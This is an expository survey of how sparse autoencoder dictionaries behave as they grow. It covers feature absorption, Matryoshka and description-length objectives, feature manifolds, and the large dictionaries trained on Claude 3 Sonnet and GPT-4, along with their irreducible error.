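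A dictionary of unlimited size would also contain tight clusters of latents. Each latent points at a data point, so the angles between latents are the angles between data points as seen from the bias. If a network produces similar activation vectors for "the" in topology and "the" in algebra, the latents for those contexts will have similar directions, whether or not the network has a separate feature for either. A smaller dictionary would also look like a summary of the larger one, since each of its latents has to cover a group of neighbouring rays. This limit would therefore produce both of the patterns that Bricken and colleagues took as signs of an ideal set of features.

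The result does not rule out that a dictionary could come close to the network's own features at some intermediate size and move away from them as it grows. The largest dictionary in the main series for the one-layer model had only one latent for every 61,000 activation vectors, and the theory does little to predict which combinations a dictionary of that size learns. If an intermediate size is best, researchers should not aim for an unlimited dictionary and need some other way to decide where to stop.

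### Training for several sizes at once

Dorrell accepts that these results apply only to ideal dictionary learning with an L1 penalty, not to any particular encoder. Replacing the L1 penalty with a fixed number of active latents does not help much. With unlimited size, a dictionary with one latent per data point then has no error. The true features also have no error if enough latents can be active, so both minimize the objective and there is no single ideal set. Chanin and colleagues also found absorption in an artificial test of this design, where silencing the general latent allows another one to be active.

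Matryoshka SAEs, named after Russian nesting dolls, change the objective more deeply. *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* describes how the researchers train several nested dictionaries together. With sizes $m_1<m_2<\dots$, the reconstruction loss is

$$\sum_{m\in\{m_1,\,m_2,\,\ldots\}}\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\mathbf{b}-\sum_{i\le m}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|^2$$

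so the first $m_1$ latents have to reproduce the activation vector as well as they can without the others. Suppose that "dog" is in the smallest dictionary and "labrador" is not. If "dog" is silent on a labrador, the smallest dictionary reproduces nothing of $(1,\,1)$ and its squared error is 2, whereas with "dog" active the error is 1. Absorption now has a cost, and when the sparsity penalty is small this cost is greater than the saving.

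On an artificial tree of 20 features, an ordinary SAE lost the parent features and the Matryoshka version recovered them. The researchers then trained SAEs with 65,536 latents on Gemma-2-2B and ran the first-letter test. With an average of 40 active latents, the Matryoshka SAE had an absorption rate of 0.05, compared with 0.49 for an ordinary SAE of the same size. It needed one latent per letter, while the ordinary one needed three. It explained 70 per cent of the variance, compared with 72 per cent for the ordinary one, and took about 50 per cent longer to train. As the number of latents grew from 4,000 to 65,000, most of the Matryoshka SAE's benchmark scores improved or held steady, while those of other designs often fell.

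This is strong evidence that much absorption comes from the objective and not from the network, but it only partly rescues the conjecture. The researchers chose the five nested sizes, from 2,048 to 65,536, and other sizes would presumably give other general latents. They also tried drawing the sizes at random, but that requires choosing a distribution. If the largest dictionary had no limit, nothing in the objective would stop its last latents from pointing at individual data points. The hierarchy would then have protected upper levels and an endless bottom level. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) points out that the problem does not go away completely even at ordinary sizes.

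### Charging for each latent

A more direct remedy is to add a penalty for using more latents. Bach and colleagues proposed this in 2008, with a mixed penalty that trades sparsity against dictionary size. In their tests on artificial data, the convex version did worse than ordinary dictionary learning when the right dictionary was small and very sparse.

*On the Sparsity-Storage-Accuracy Tradeoff in Parsimoniously Activated Dictionary Learning* (2026) uses a different penalty. It adds each latent's highest activity across the data to the squared error and the L1 term. A latent that never fires adds nothing to this penalty, and one that fires adds its highest activity only once, however many data points use it.

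The objective now heavily penalizes using one latent per data point, but adding latents for common combinations can still lower the total. In the example of $(1,\,1)$, a combination latent adds a one-time penalty of 1.41. With an L1 penalty of 0.1 per unit of activity, it reduces the L1 term by about 0.059 each time the combination occurs, so adding it lowers the total once the combination has occurred 25 times. More combinations reach that number as the sample grows, so the dictionary is finite for each sample but has no fixed size.

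Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, derive the charge from a general principle, that the best explanation is the one with the shortest description. Imagine sending an activation vector to someone who already has the dictionary. For each active latent, the message must say which one it is and how active it is, which takes at most about

$$L_0\,(B+\log_2 D)$$

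bits, where $L_0$ is the number of active latents, $D$ is the dictionary size and $B$ is the number of bits for one activity. An SAE for GPT-2 with 25,000 latents, 65 of them active, needs 1,405 bits per token at $B=7$. Sending the 768 original numbers at the same precision takes 5,376.

The dictionary at the other extreme has a latent for every possible text of 128 tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues calculate that it needs 13,993 bits, but they seem to have multiplied the two terms in the brackets instead of adding them. The formula gives about 2,006 bits, still more than the SAE needs.

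However, the comparison changes if the dictionary has to cover only its training sample. With one latent for each of 8 billion activation vectors, the formula gives 40 bits per token, far less than for the SAE. But the formula leaves out the bits needed to send the dictionary, which Ayonrinde and colleagues treat as negligible for large samples. They aren't negligible when the dictionary grows with the sample. At 5,376 bits for each direction, the total is about 5,400 bits per token, more than for the ordinary SAE. Description length therefore rules out the trivial solution only if it includes the bits for the dictionary.

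They tried the approach on images of handwritten digits, comparing SAEs of different widths that had about the same error. The latents of the widest and sparsest SAEs looked like whole digits from the dataset, and those of the narrowest looked like small fragments. An SAE between these extremes gave the shortest description, and its latents looked like pen strokes. The conjecture requires this kind of optimum at a moderate size, although the SAEs here described the images themselves and not a network's activations. The paper also cites an earlier experiment by Bricken and colleagues on artificial data, in which a related measure changed direction at the correct number of features.

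Whether this criterion favours splitting depends on how the features are correlated. Suppose that two on-off features, A and B, each occur on 10 per cent of inputs. If they are independent, coding them separately takes 0.938 bits per input, while coding them with three latents for "only A", "only B" and "both" takes 0.954, so the criterion favours the separate features. If they occur together on 5 per cent of inputs, the three latents take 0.859 bits and the criterion favours splitting. Real features are often correlated, so this criterion would still replace some of them with combinations.

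Hierarchies are harder still. If "animal" occurs on 10 per cent of inputs and "bird" on half of those, an ordinary dictionary that keeps both latents intact needs 0.755 bits per input, compared with 0.573 for one with "bird" and "animal other than a bird". Minimising description length therefore also leads to absorption, unless the dictionary is a tree, in which the message encodes the state of "bird" only when "animal" is active. A tree needs 0.569 bits, less than 1 per cent better than absorption. The saving depends on the researcher building the tree into the dictionary, and Ayonrinde and colleagues used their criterion only to choose among finished SAEs, not to train one.

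## Continuous quantities that can fill a dictionary of any size

A tree can organise "animal" and "bird" because they are separate concepts, but quantities such as temperature or the number of characters since the last line break do not divide naturally into a list of values. If a network represents such a quantity along a curve, a dictionary can only approximate the curve with straight directions, and extra latents can always make the approximation finer. Researchers call the curve, or a surface with more dimensions, a feature manifold, and say that latents tile the manifold when each responds to one part of it.

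### A circle cut into 8, 64 and 512 pieces

Suppose a network represents an angle as a point on a circle of radius 1, centred on the dictionary's bias. The dictionary has $n$ evenly spaced latents, and only the nearest one fires. If the point is at an angle $\varphi$ from that latent's direction, the best possible copy has a squared error of $\sin^2\varphi$, and $\varphi$ is never more than $\pi/n$. Averaged over the circle, the error is

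$$\frac12-\frac{\sin(2\pi/n)}{4\pi/n}\;\approx\;\frac{\pi^2}{3n^2}$$

| Latents | Arc per latent | Average error, one latent active | Total activity for a perfect copy, two latents active |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90° | 18% | 1.273 |
| 8 | 45° | 5.0% | 1.055 |
| 64 | 5.6° | 0.080% | 1.0008 |
| 512 | 0.7° | 0.0013% | 1.00001 |

Eight times as many latents reduce the error by a factor of about 64, and no finite number brings it to zero.

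However, if two latents can fire at once, four are enough for a perfect copy, because latents pointing right, left, up and down work as two ordinary coordinates. Adding more latents then reduces only the L1 penalty, which is proportional to the last column. The penalty falls by 17 per cent from 4 latents to 8, but by less than 0.1 per cent from 64 to 512. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (Michaud, Gorton and McGrath, 2025) reports a similar result for SAEs trained on a circle, where the loss kept falling for dozens of latents and then levelled off.

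Manifolds with more dimensions use up far more latents. With $n$ latents on a smooth $D$-dimensional manifold, the width of each piece shrinks as $n^{-1/D}$, and the error shrinks roughly as the square of the width, $n^{-2/D}$. Halving the error takes about 1.4 times as many latents on a curve, but 8 times as many on a six-dimensional manifold.

### Two readings of splitting

The narrow latents from feature splitting may be the network's own features, as Bricken and colleagues conjectured. Alternatively, the network may represent a few continuous variables, which the dictionary divides into small ranges.

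A thought experiment from an online forum illustrates the second possibility. A network draws whatever animal the user asks for. Its first thirty layers turn the request into fifty numbers, such as furriness, size and tail length, and the next thirty layers produce the drawing from those numbers alone. No part of these later layers is specific to giraffes, and setting the fifty numbers to fit a unicorn would produce a drawing of one even if the training data contained no unicorns. An SAE trained on the later layers would still probably find latents for "giraffe" and "elephant", and a larger SAE might add one for "fat giraffe".

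The L1 penalty favours whole animals for the same reason that it favours "red circle" in Smith's example, but the reduction is much larger. If an animal has fifty attributes at right angles, each of strength 1, representing it with one dictionary element instead of fifty lowers the penalty from $50\lambda$ to about $7.1\lambda$.

One reply in the same discussion was that a language model performs a huge number of tasks, and each input involves only a few of them. So latents are scarce, and a dictionary may do better to use fifty for the attributes than a thousand for individual animals. This is a reasonable defence of dictionaries of ordinary size, but it doesn't support the conjecture, which assumes that latents are unlimited.

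Even when a network clearly represents a continuous quantity, the same data can support both descriptions. Modell (2026), in *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition*, used the names of 29,503 songs, films and books to find a curve for release dates in Llama 2-7b, an open language model. The curve can be written as

$$\phi(z)=\mathbf{u}_1f_1(z)+\dots+\mathbf{u}_df_d(z)$$

where $z$ is the date, each $\mathbf{u}_k$ is a direction and each $f_k$ is a smooth function of the date. The choice of directions is arbitrary up to a rotation. When Modell rotated the first five functions to make them as sparse as possible, they roughly separated the decades from the 1950s to the 2010s. A latent for "the 1970s" could therefore be a sparse way of describing the curve, with no separate feature behind it.

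Interventions are better evidence than the latents themselves for deciding between the two readings. The weekday circle in Llama supports the first, since the network seems to have seven states there with little between them. The unicorn test would support the second, because a network that responds sensibly to a new combination of values is using the variables rather than a stored list of cases.

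### Common manifolds against rare features

Whichever reading is right, a dictionary that spends its latents on slicing has fewer left for other things. Michaud and colleagues modelled this as a problem of allocation. They assumed that each latent serves only one feature and that different features occupy perpendicular subspaces. If feature $i$ occurs in a share $p_i$ of inputs and gets $n_i$ latents out of a total of $N$, training minimises

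$$\sum_i p_i\,L_i(n_i),\qquad \sum_i n_i=N$$

where $L_i(n_i)$ is the loss on feature $i$. An on-off feature gains nothing from a second latent. If all features are of this kind, the best dictionary covers the $N$ most common ones, and enlarging it adds rarer ones in order.

Now suppose that every feature is a manifold whose loss falls as $n_i^{-\beta}$, and that frequency falls with rank as $p_i\propto i^{-(1+\alpha)}$. At the optimum, one more latent must be equally useful wherever it goes, which gives

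$$n_i\;\propto\;i^{-(1+\alpha)/(1+\beta)}$$

If $\beta$ is smaller than $\alpha$, this falls off so steeply that the most common manifolds keep a fixed share of the latents however large the dictionary becomes. The number of features that get at least one latent then grows only as $N^{(1+\beta)/(1+\alpha)}$. With $\alpha=0.5$ and $\beta=0.05$, for example, a dictionary with ten times as many latents would have latents for about five times as many features. If $\beta$ is larger than $\alpha$, the number of features that get at least one latent grows in proportion to $N$.

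A single manifold can cause the problem. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a manifold, with $\beta$ far below $\alpha$, a dictionary of 100 million latents found 3 million features and used the other 97 million latents to represent the manifold.

The relation between error and dimension suggests that only manifolds with more than four dimensions are a concern, because only then would $\beta$ fall below 0.5. A smooth curve has a $\beta$ of about 2 and a surface about 1, both well above 0.5, so a circle of months is probably harmless. The tests on artificial data are consistent with this, since spheres in six to eight dimensions could take up at least 10,000 latents before the loss levelled off.

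Those spheres had a fixed radius, but in real networks a feature's intensity also varies, which moves the point towards or away from the centre. When Michaud and colleagues let the radius vary between 0.5 and 2, adding latents stopped helping the SAEs at about two per dimension, one for each direction along each axis. They say this is probably the strongest argument against the problem occurring in practice.

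The encoder is a likely reason for the levelling off. In a dictionary of 64, a ReLU latent would fire only within 2.8 degrees of its direction at radius 1, but the same latent would fire within 60 degrees at radius 2, so it can't select a narrow slice at every intensity. Dictionary learning without an encoder could select one, as Dorrell's limit of one latent per ray shows. The levelling off may therefore be a property of these SAEs, and a more powerful method might keep learning narrower slices.

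### Signs of tiling in real dictionaries

To estimate $\alpha$, Michaud and colleagues ranked the latents of two Gemma Scope SAEs by how often they fire. Frequency fell roughly as rank to the power −0.74 in one and −0.57 in the other, which they took to imply an $\alpha$ between 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in their model is $-(1+\alpha)$, so these slopes would make $\alpha$ negative, and $\beta$ could not be smaller than a negative $\alpha$. This offers little reassurance about tiling, because tiling would itself flatten the slope by dividing a frequently active manifold among many rarely active latents.

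They also looked for latents with almost the same direction, since each latent should have such a neighbour if many of them tile a curve. In the 512-latent circle, adjacent directions have a cosine similarity of 0.9999. The SAEs for layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B had few such pairs. Some SAEs had between 10 and 100 latents with a neighbour above 0.97, but in the one SAE they examined closely, all of those neighbours were dead, meaning they never fired across more than 250 million tokens. In an SAE for InceptionV1, a meaningful fraction of latents had very close neighbours, but these could be duplicates, which the L1 penalty does little to discourage.

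The crowding test works best for low-dimensional manifolds, which matter least. Ten thousand latents spread over a sphere in seven dimensions would have nearest neighbours at a cosine of only about 0.9, which would not stand out. Michaud and colleagues leave open whether real SAEs waste latents by spreading them over a manifold like this.

In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly each layer's reconstruction error falls as the dictionary grows, using 844 Gemma Scope SAEs that cover all 68 layers of two Gemma 2 models. The geometry of a layer's activation vectors predicted this rate, even for layers left out of the fit, and predicted it better than the layer's depth did. They then trained SAEs on 150 artificial manifolds, where they could vary dimension and curvature separately. Dimension determined how fast the error fell, and curvature determined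 how much error remained with the largest dictionary.

This is decent evidence that real activation vectors lie on something like curved manifolds. The "wall" in the title, meaning error that no increase in size would remove, is less certain, because most layers had SAEs of only two sizes, too few to estimate that error. On the circle, curvature slows the fall in error as the dictionary grows but never stops it.

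### Three ways to cover a manifold

Researchers at Goodfire, an interpretability company, asked how SAEs divide up a manifold in practice. Bhalla, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?*, distinguish three regimes. In compact capture, a small fixed group $S$ of latents works as a set of shared coordinates, so that

$$\Big\|\mathbf{x}-\sum_{i\in S}f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i\Big\|\le\varepsilon$$

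for every point $\mathbf{x}$ on the manifold, and $S$ has no more latents than the manifold's subspace has dimensions. In shattering, different points use almost entirely different latents, and in the extreme case each point has its own. In dilution, many latents respond to overlapping regions, and no small group is enough.

The definition of capture is a little strict. Latents cannot be negative, so at least three are needed to reach every point on a circle centred on the bias.

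Bhalla and colleagues first tested SAEs on artificial data with 48 known manifolds, including circles, spheres, doughnuts and Möbius strips, in a 128-dimensional space. Each data point was the sum of points on four manifolds. The dictionaries had 512 latents, and the researchers varied how many could be active at once, from 3 to 25. The SAEs shattered the manifolds with the fewest active latents, diluted them with the most, and captured them best with near four.

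They then trained five designs of SAE, with 32,768 or 65,536 latents, on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B. To find the manifolds, they used prompts that vary one quantity, such as "Today it's 70 degrees Fahrenheit outside" with different temperatures. For each manifold, they added latents to the group one at a time, choosing the most useful first. The explained variance kept rising well after the number of latents exceeded the number of dimensions the manifold occupies, which puts these SAEs in the dilution regime.

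Goodfire's *Can SAEs Capture Neural Geometry?* describes two temperature latents at opposite ends of the curve, one labelled "Cold weather and its effects" and the other for extreme heat. Both labels are accurate, but neither shows that the network has a temperature scale. To represent calendar years, most SAEs learned some latents that fire every ten years, on a particular final digit, and others that encode the decade. This takes fewer latents than slicing, since ten for the digits and twenty for the decades cover 200 years.

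Moving the activation vector along a manifold also changed the network's predictions smoothly, for instance from "cold" towards "hot". Bhalla and colleagues take this as evidence that the network uses the manifold. This result shows that the direction of movement matters, but it is weak evidence of a continuous variable. The probabilities would also change smoothly if the vector moved between two discrete states, such as Wednesday and Thursday, which is one of their examples.

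The experiments provide little evidence about the unlimited dictionary, because they mainly varied the number of active latents rather than the dictionary's size. They are more relevant to the claim about clusters. In a very small test using the top three latents for each of colours, days and temperature, similarity of direction failed to sort the nine latents into their groups, but patterns in whether they fired together or separately succeeded. This suggests that latents on the same manifold need not form a tight cluster, and that a map of directions could miss the manifold altogether.

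### Counting characters in Claude 3.5 Haiku

*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (Gurnee, Ameisen and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed account of what a network does with a manifold. It studies how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a language model from Anthropic, where the research was also done, places line breaks in fixed-width text. The network receives tokens, not characters, but it has to count the characters since the last line break, compare the count with the width of earlier lines, and determine whether the next word will fit.

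In a dictionary of 10 million latents, ten respond to the character count. One fires at about 35 to 55 characters and another at 45 to 65, and the ranges widen as the count rises. At most counts, two of the ten are active. Gurnee and colleagues also averaged the activation vectors at each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions contain 95 per cent of its variance. The ten latents reproduce the curve closely, with slight kinks near each latent's direction.

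A curve that twists through six dimensions keeps neighbouring counts apart while the vectors stay about the same length. On a straight line, 150 distinguishable counts would need either very long vectors or very small gaps, and giving each count its own dimension would take 150 dimensions. A linear probe can still predict the count with an $R^2$ of 0.985.

The curve also makes it easy to compare the character count with the line width, which is represented by another curve. Certain attention heads, the units that make up an attention block, rotate one curve against the other so that each count lines up with a slightly larger width. Such a head attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One head can't distinguish 5 remaining characters from 17, so the model combines several heads with different offsets. This rotation would not be possible on a straight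 line, which linear operations can only stretch and shift.

Later, the network represents the remaining space and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces. A flat boundary between "the word fits" and "the word does not fit" predicts real line breaks fairly well.

Interventions support this account. Removing the six dimensions made predictions much worse only where the next token was a line break. In a prompt 42 characters into a line, replacing the average vector for 42 with the average for another count changed whether the network broke the line, even when the replacement affected only those six dimensions.

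Gurnee and colleagues regard the ten latents and the curve as two descriptions of the same object, and they needed the latents to find the curve. Their early attempts with probes failed because they did not know which quantities to look for. But describing the rotation through latents means listing every interaction between the latents for count and those for width, which they call a "complexity tax".

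Dictionaries of different sizes had latents covering very similar ranges of the character count, so in this case more latents did not simply mean finer slices. The latents did split in another way. Of three that cover roughly 20 to 45 characters, one fires at any line width, one fires more on wide lines, and one fires more near the end of the line. Instead of dividing the count further, the dictionary seems to have begun dividing its combinations with other variables.

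A later experiment suggests that the curve is only part of the mechanism. In *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal*, Todd, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found a similar helix in Llama-3.1-8B, which misplaced line breaks by 13.5 characters on average. They trained the network only to bring its helix closer to an ideal one, with no feedback about line breaks, and the error fell to 7.3 characters. Ordinary training on line breaks reduced it to 4.6. But when they copied the improved helix into the original network, the error fell only to 12.9. Training the network to reshape its helix was effective, but most of the improvement came from changes outside the three dimensions they had chosen.

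### A list of manifolds

If manifolds are the units, an ideal set would contain one entry for character count, not ten latents or 150. Modell's version of superposition indicates what such a set must specify. It writes the activation vector as

$$\mathbf{x}=\phi_1(z_1)+\dots+\phi_m(z_m)+\boldsymbol{\eta}$$

where each $z_i$ is the value of one concept, $\phi_i$ places that value in activation space, and $\boldsymbol{\eta}$ is everything else. An entry therefore needs the range of possible values (a line, a circle, a surface), the subspace that the manifold occupies, and its exact shape there. It should also record how the manifold's intensity varies and how to tell when the concept is absent. An ordinary on-off feature is the simplest case, with a single direction as its manifold.

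Such a list could stay finite while the number of latents grew without limit, so a revised conjecture might hold where the original fails. The list would also include the order of the weekdays, which Mendel complained is missing from a perfect dictionary.

The revised version also has a trivial solution: a single manifold that contains every activation vector, which would be as uninformative as a latent for every data point. Avoiding it requires a rule for when to divide a manifold. Engels and colleagues' test of whether a feature splits into simpler ones is a start, but it leaves some cases unresolved. For example, character count and line width could be two curves or one surface, and the latents that respond to both are consistent with either.

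There is also no established way to find the entries. Modell's probe needs labelled values of a concept the researcher already has in mind. Bhalla and colleagues grouped latents by their firing patterns without labels and recovered temperature, colours and political bias. They also found a manifold they had not been looking for, for the degree of uncertainty in scientific measurements. They consider the method unreliable because many latents respond to several things at once, and describe it as a workaround until someone designs a dictionary whose basic elements are manifolds.

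## Dictionaries with millions of latents in Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4

The most direct way to test whether larger dictionaries approach a complete list is to build a very large one for a capable model. In 2024, Anthropic did this for Claude 3 Sonnet and OpenAI did it for GPT-4. Both teams found large numbers of interpretable latents, but neither dictionary came close to covering everything in the activation vectors.

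### Three dictionaries for Claude 3 Sonnet

In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs on activations from the residual stream of Claude 3 Sonnet, the running vector that each layer reads from and adds to. They took the activations from halfway through the model, where they expected to find abstract features. The SAEs had the same basic design as those for the one-layer model, with a ReLU encoder and an L1 penalty.

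| Latents | Share that were dead | Live latents (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 1,048,576 | 2% | 1.0 million |
| 4,194,304 | 35% | 2.7 million |
| 33,554,432 | 65% | 12 million |

The largest dictionary has 32 times as many latents as the smallest but only about 11 times as many live ones. A latent counted as dead if it never fired on a sample of 10 million tokens. A latent that fires on average once in 100 million tokens would have about a 90 per cent chance of counting as dead, so a few of the dead latents may fire, but very rarely.

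In all three dictionaries, an average of fewer than 300 latents were active per token, and the reconstruction explained at least 65 per cent of the variance. The team chose how long to train the largest dictionary by minimising loss for a fixed computing budget, so longer training might have improved it.

Many of the latents are far more abstract than those of the one-layer model. One fires on mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge in languages including Chinese, Russian and Greek, and on pictures of the bridge, although the SAE's training data contained only text. Another fires on the misspelt variable name "rihgt" in Python, C and Scheme, but not on the same misspelling in an English sentence. It also fires on other programming errors, such as division by zero.

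Changing the activity along these directions can change the network's output in the expected way. When the researchers held the code-error latent at three times its highest normal activity, Claude produced an error message for a correct program. When they set it to a large negative value on a program with a bug, Claude gave the output the program would have had without the bug. Both settings are extreme, so the results are better evidence of what a direction means than of how the network uses it on ordinary inputs.

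The dictionaries also contain latents related to deception, power-seeking and backdoors in code. Templeton and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from these latents, because a model can represent the concept of lying without lying.

### What the larger dictionaries added

Latents also split in Claude 3 Sonnet, as Bricken and colleagues saw in the one-layer model. The smallest dictionary has one latent for San Francisco, the middle one has two and the largest has eleven. Latents for related concepts have similar directions. The latents for Alcatraz and the Presidio are close to the one for the Golden Gate Bridge, those for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite are further away, and those for tourist regions in France and Scotland are further still.

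But some latents in the larger dictionaries had no broader version in the smallest. The two larger dictionaries had a group of latents for earthquakes, and Templeton and colleagues found nothing related among the nearest latents in the smallest one. This counts somewhat against the idea that a small dictionary summarizes a large one, because the smallest dictionary seems to have left out a whole subject and not just detail.

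The researchers also looked for concepts missing from the largest dictionary, which had 34 million latents. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every London borough and dozens of streets in many parts of the city, but only about 60 per cent of the boroughs had a corresponding latent.

### Frequency and dictionary size

To find out which concepts get a latent, Templeton and colleagues tested 100 to 200 words in each of four categories: chemical elements, cities, animals, and fruits and vegetables. They gave Claude a prompt ending with each word and took the five most active latents. Claude described each latent based on the text that activated it, and a person judged whether any of the descriptions was specific to the concept. They then compared the results with how often each word appears in text similar to the SAE's training data.

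Common words usually had a latent and rare ones usually did not. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of a latent was similar across categories, and slightly below

$$\frac{1}{\text{number of live latents}}$$

For the largest dictionary, that is a little less than one occurrence in 12 million tokens. When the researchers multiplied each word's frequency by the number of live latents, the curves for the three dictionaries nearly coincided.

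Zipf's law would produce this pattern, and Templeton and colleagues mention it as a possible explanation. Under this law, the $n$th most common item has a frequency of roughly $C/n$ for some constant $C$. If a dictionary with $N$ live latents covers the $N$ most common concepts, the rarest one it covers has a frequency of roughly $C/N$. A dictionary with ten times as many live latents would then cover concepts down to about a tenth of that frequency.

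A concept that occurs once in a billion tokens would therefore need a dictionary with about a billion live latents. If 65 per cent of latents were dead, as in the largest dictionary, the total would be about 2.9 billion, 85 times as many as that dictionary has. Templeton and colleagues expect the training data to grow in proportion to the number of latents, since each concept has to appear in the data some minimum number of times. The compute required depends on the number of latents multiplied by the number of training steps, so it would rise about 7,000-fold.

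This is a serious obstacle to listing everything that might be dangerous in a model, because a dangerous concept may be very rare in ordinary text. Training the dictionary on text where the concept is common might help, but only if someone already suspects the concept is there.

It is less clear whether the network has a feature for each missing latent. Templeton and colleagues point out that latents for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" would together specify New York City, so a dictionary may capture a concept without giving it a latent. The network might also represent the city by combining features. In that case, a larger dictionary with a latent for New York City would have learned a combination, like the "red circle" latent in Smith's example, instead of recovering a missing feature. The frequency rule predicts when such a latent will appear whether or not the network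 has a matching feature.

The SAE was also trained on text very similar to Claude's training text. A rare concept may lack a latent because it appeared too rarely in the SAE's training text or because it appeared too rarely in Claude's, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

### Sixteen million latents for GPT-4

Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI trained a dictionary of 16 million latents on GPT-4's activations over 40 billion tokens (*Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, 2024). They took the activations from the residual stream five-sixths of the way through the network. The encoder keeps only the $k$ most active latents on each token instead of using an L1 penalty, so the researchers can set sparsity exactly and the latents' activations do not shrink.

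Only 7 per cent of the latents in the GPT-4 dictionary were dead, compared with 90 per cent in tests on GPT-2 that took no steps to prevent dead latents. Most of the reduction came from initialising each latent's encoder weights parallel to its decoder direction and adding a loss term that trained dead latents to reproduce what the live ones had missed. The fact that 65 per cent of latents were dead in Anthropic's largest dictionary is therefore poor evidence that Claude had no more features to find.

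Larger dictionaries generally did better on Gao and colleagues' measures, which included whether a latent could predict a known property such as a text's sentiment. But many latents in the GPT-4 dictionary still fired on text with no single clear theme. Gao and colleagues also warn that automatic descriptions become more misleading as latents get narrower. For example, if a latent fires only at the end of "don't stop" or "can't stop", the description "stop" can still score well because some scoring methods barely penalize overly broad descriptions.

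Replacing GPT-4's activation vectors with the reconstructions recovered 98.2 per cent of the loss, but that measure tends to overstate how good the reconstructions are. By a stricter comparison, GPT-4 with the reconstructions predicted text about as well as a model trained with 10 per cent of GPT-4's computing budget. The parts of the vectors that the dictionary missed evidently contribute a lot to the network's predictions.

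### A floor on the error

Gao and colleagues also trained a series of smaller dictionaries until they stopped improving and fitted a formula to the error. For $n$ latents, of which $k$ are active on each token, the share of variance left unexplained is

$$L(n,k)=0.607\,k^{0.26}\,n^{-(0.017+0.042\ln k)}+0.267\,k^{-0.085}$$

The formula holds only when $k$ is small compared with the width of the network. For $k=128$ it becomes

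$$L\approx 2.14\,n^{-0.22}+0.177$$

As $n$ grows, the first term shrinks towards zero while the second, called the irreducible loss, stays the same. The formula fitted the measurements substantially better with the irreducible loss included.

| Latents | Unexplained variance, 32 active | Unexplained variance, 128 active |
|---|---|---|
| 131,072 | 41.9% | 33.6% |
| 16.8 million | 29.9% | 23.1% |
| 1 billion | 25.0% | 19.9% |
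| No limit | 19.9% | 17.7% |

These values are calculated from the formula, not measured. The row for 16.8 million does not describe the GPT-4 dictionary of that size, which the team did not have the compute to train until it stopped improving. With 128 active latents, halving the first term takes about 23 times as many latents. Each fourfold increase in active latents lowers the floor by only about 11 per cent.

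The formula must fail at some dictionary size. Taken literally, the last row means that even an unlimited dictionary would miss almost a fifth of the variance, but a dictionary with a latent in every direction would miss none.

That size may be far out of reach. Suppose a dictionary had to contain, for every direction in a 768-dimensional space (the width of the smallest GPT-2), one latent that leaves at most 10 per cent of the squared length unexplained. It would need something like $10^{384}$ latents. If part of each activation vector is unstructured noise, as Gao and colleagues suggest, the error from that part would fall so slowly as the dictionary grows that it would look like a floor in any experiment. Curved, high-dimensional features could have a similar effect.

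So the floor probably describes the sizes researchers can reach rather than the mathematical limit. Either case is a problem for the conjecture, because a dictionary that settles at a practical size will probably leave out a sizeable part of the activation vector, and the infinite dictionary that leaves nothing out is useless as a list. The conjecture could still be true of the features if the remainder is noise that the network doesn't use, but the fitted curve doesn't measure what the remainder does.

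With the number of active latents held fixed, larger models in the GPT-4 family needed larger dictionaries to reach the same error, and their error fell more slowly as the dictionaries grew.

### Predictable and unpredictable error

Researchers call the unexplained part of the activation vectors "dark matter". Engels, Riggs and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied it by trying to predict the SAE's error from the activation vector with a linear map:

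$$\mathbf{x}-\hat{\mathbf{x}}=A\mathbf{x}+\mathbf{c}+\mathbf{r}$$

Here $A$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are the matrix and offset that best predict the error, and $\mathbf{r}$ is the remaining error. The linear map accounted for about half of the error vector. It predicted the error's size much better, explaining more than 90 per cent of the variation.

Features missing from the dictionary should produce predictable error. Suppose the network represents two features at right angles and the dictionary has a latent for only the first. The error is then the second feature's contribution to the vector, which a linear map can obtain by projecting the vector onto that feature's direction. As the dictionary grows and gains latents for more features, the predictable part of the error should shrink, and it did in the experiments. The unpredictable part stayed roughly constant when the dictionary grew but the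 number of active latents did not change.

This resembles the formula for GPT-4, in which one term falls with size and the other does not. The resemblance does not show that a larger dictionary would remove the predictable error and leave the rest, because faults other than missing features also produce predictable error. If an SAE made every activity 10 per cent too small, a linear map could predict the resulting error exactly, even with no feature missing.

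The unpredictable part of the error is harder to explain. Engels, Riggs and Tegmark found that it accounts for a proportional share of the damage to the network's predictions, so it does not appear to be harmless noise. Simple curves can't explain why it stays constant as the number of latents grows. Slicing a curve into pieces does produce unpredictable error. For the circle with eight latents and one active at a time, a linear map can predict only about 5 per cent of the error, but that error falls quickly as latents are added.

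The encoder is another candidate. Shi and colleagues report that a single linear map can read every combination of active features correctly only if the layer's width is nearly the square of the number of active features. A method that searches for the sparsest solution needs a width that grows only slightly faster than that number. For 300 active features, the square is 90,000, which is far larger than the width of most language models' residual streams. An SAE's encoder is a linear map followed by a simple cutoff, so it may make errors that no number of latents would remove.

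But when Engels, Riggs and Tegmark replaced the encoder with a search for the best latents on each token, the unpredictable error fell only very slightly. This suggests that the encoder is not the main cause of this error, although the directions were learned with the weaker encoder and might have been different with a better one.

### Dictionary size in 2026

In several of the more notable studies since 2024, researchers have not prioritized larger dictionaries. Gurnee and colleagues used 10 million latents for Claude 3.5 Haiku in 2025, and Bhalla and colleagues used at most 65,536 for Llama-3.1-8B in 2026. Both groups were studying particular structures in a network and did not need a complete list of its concepts.

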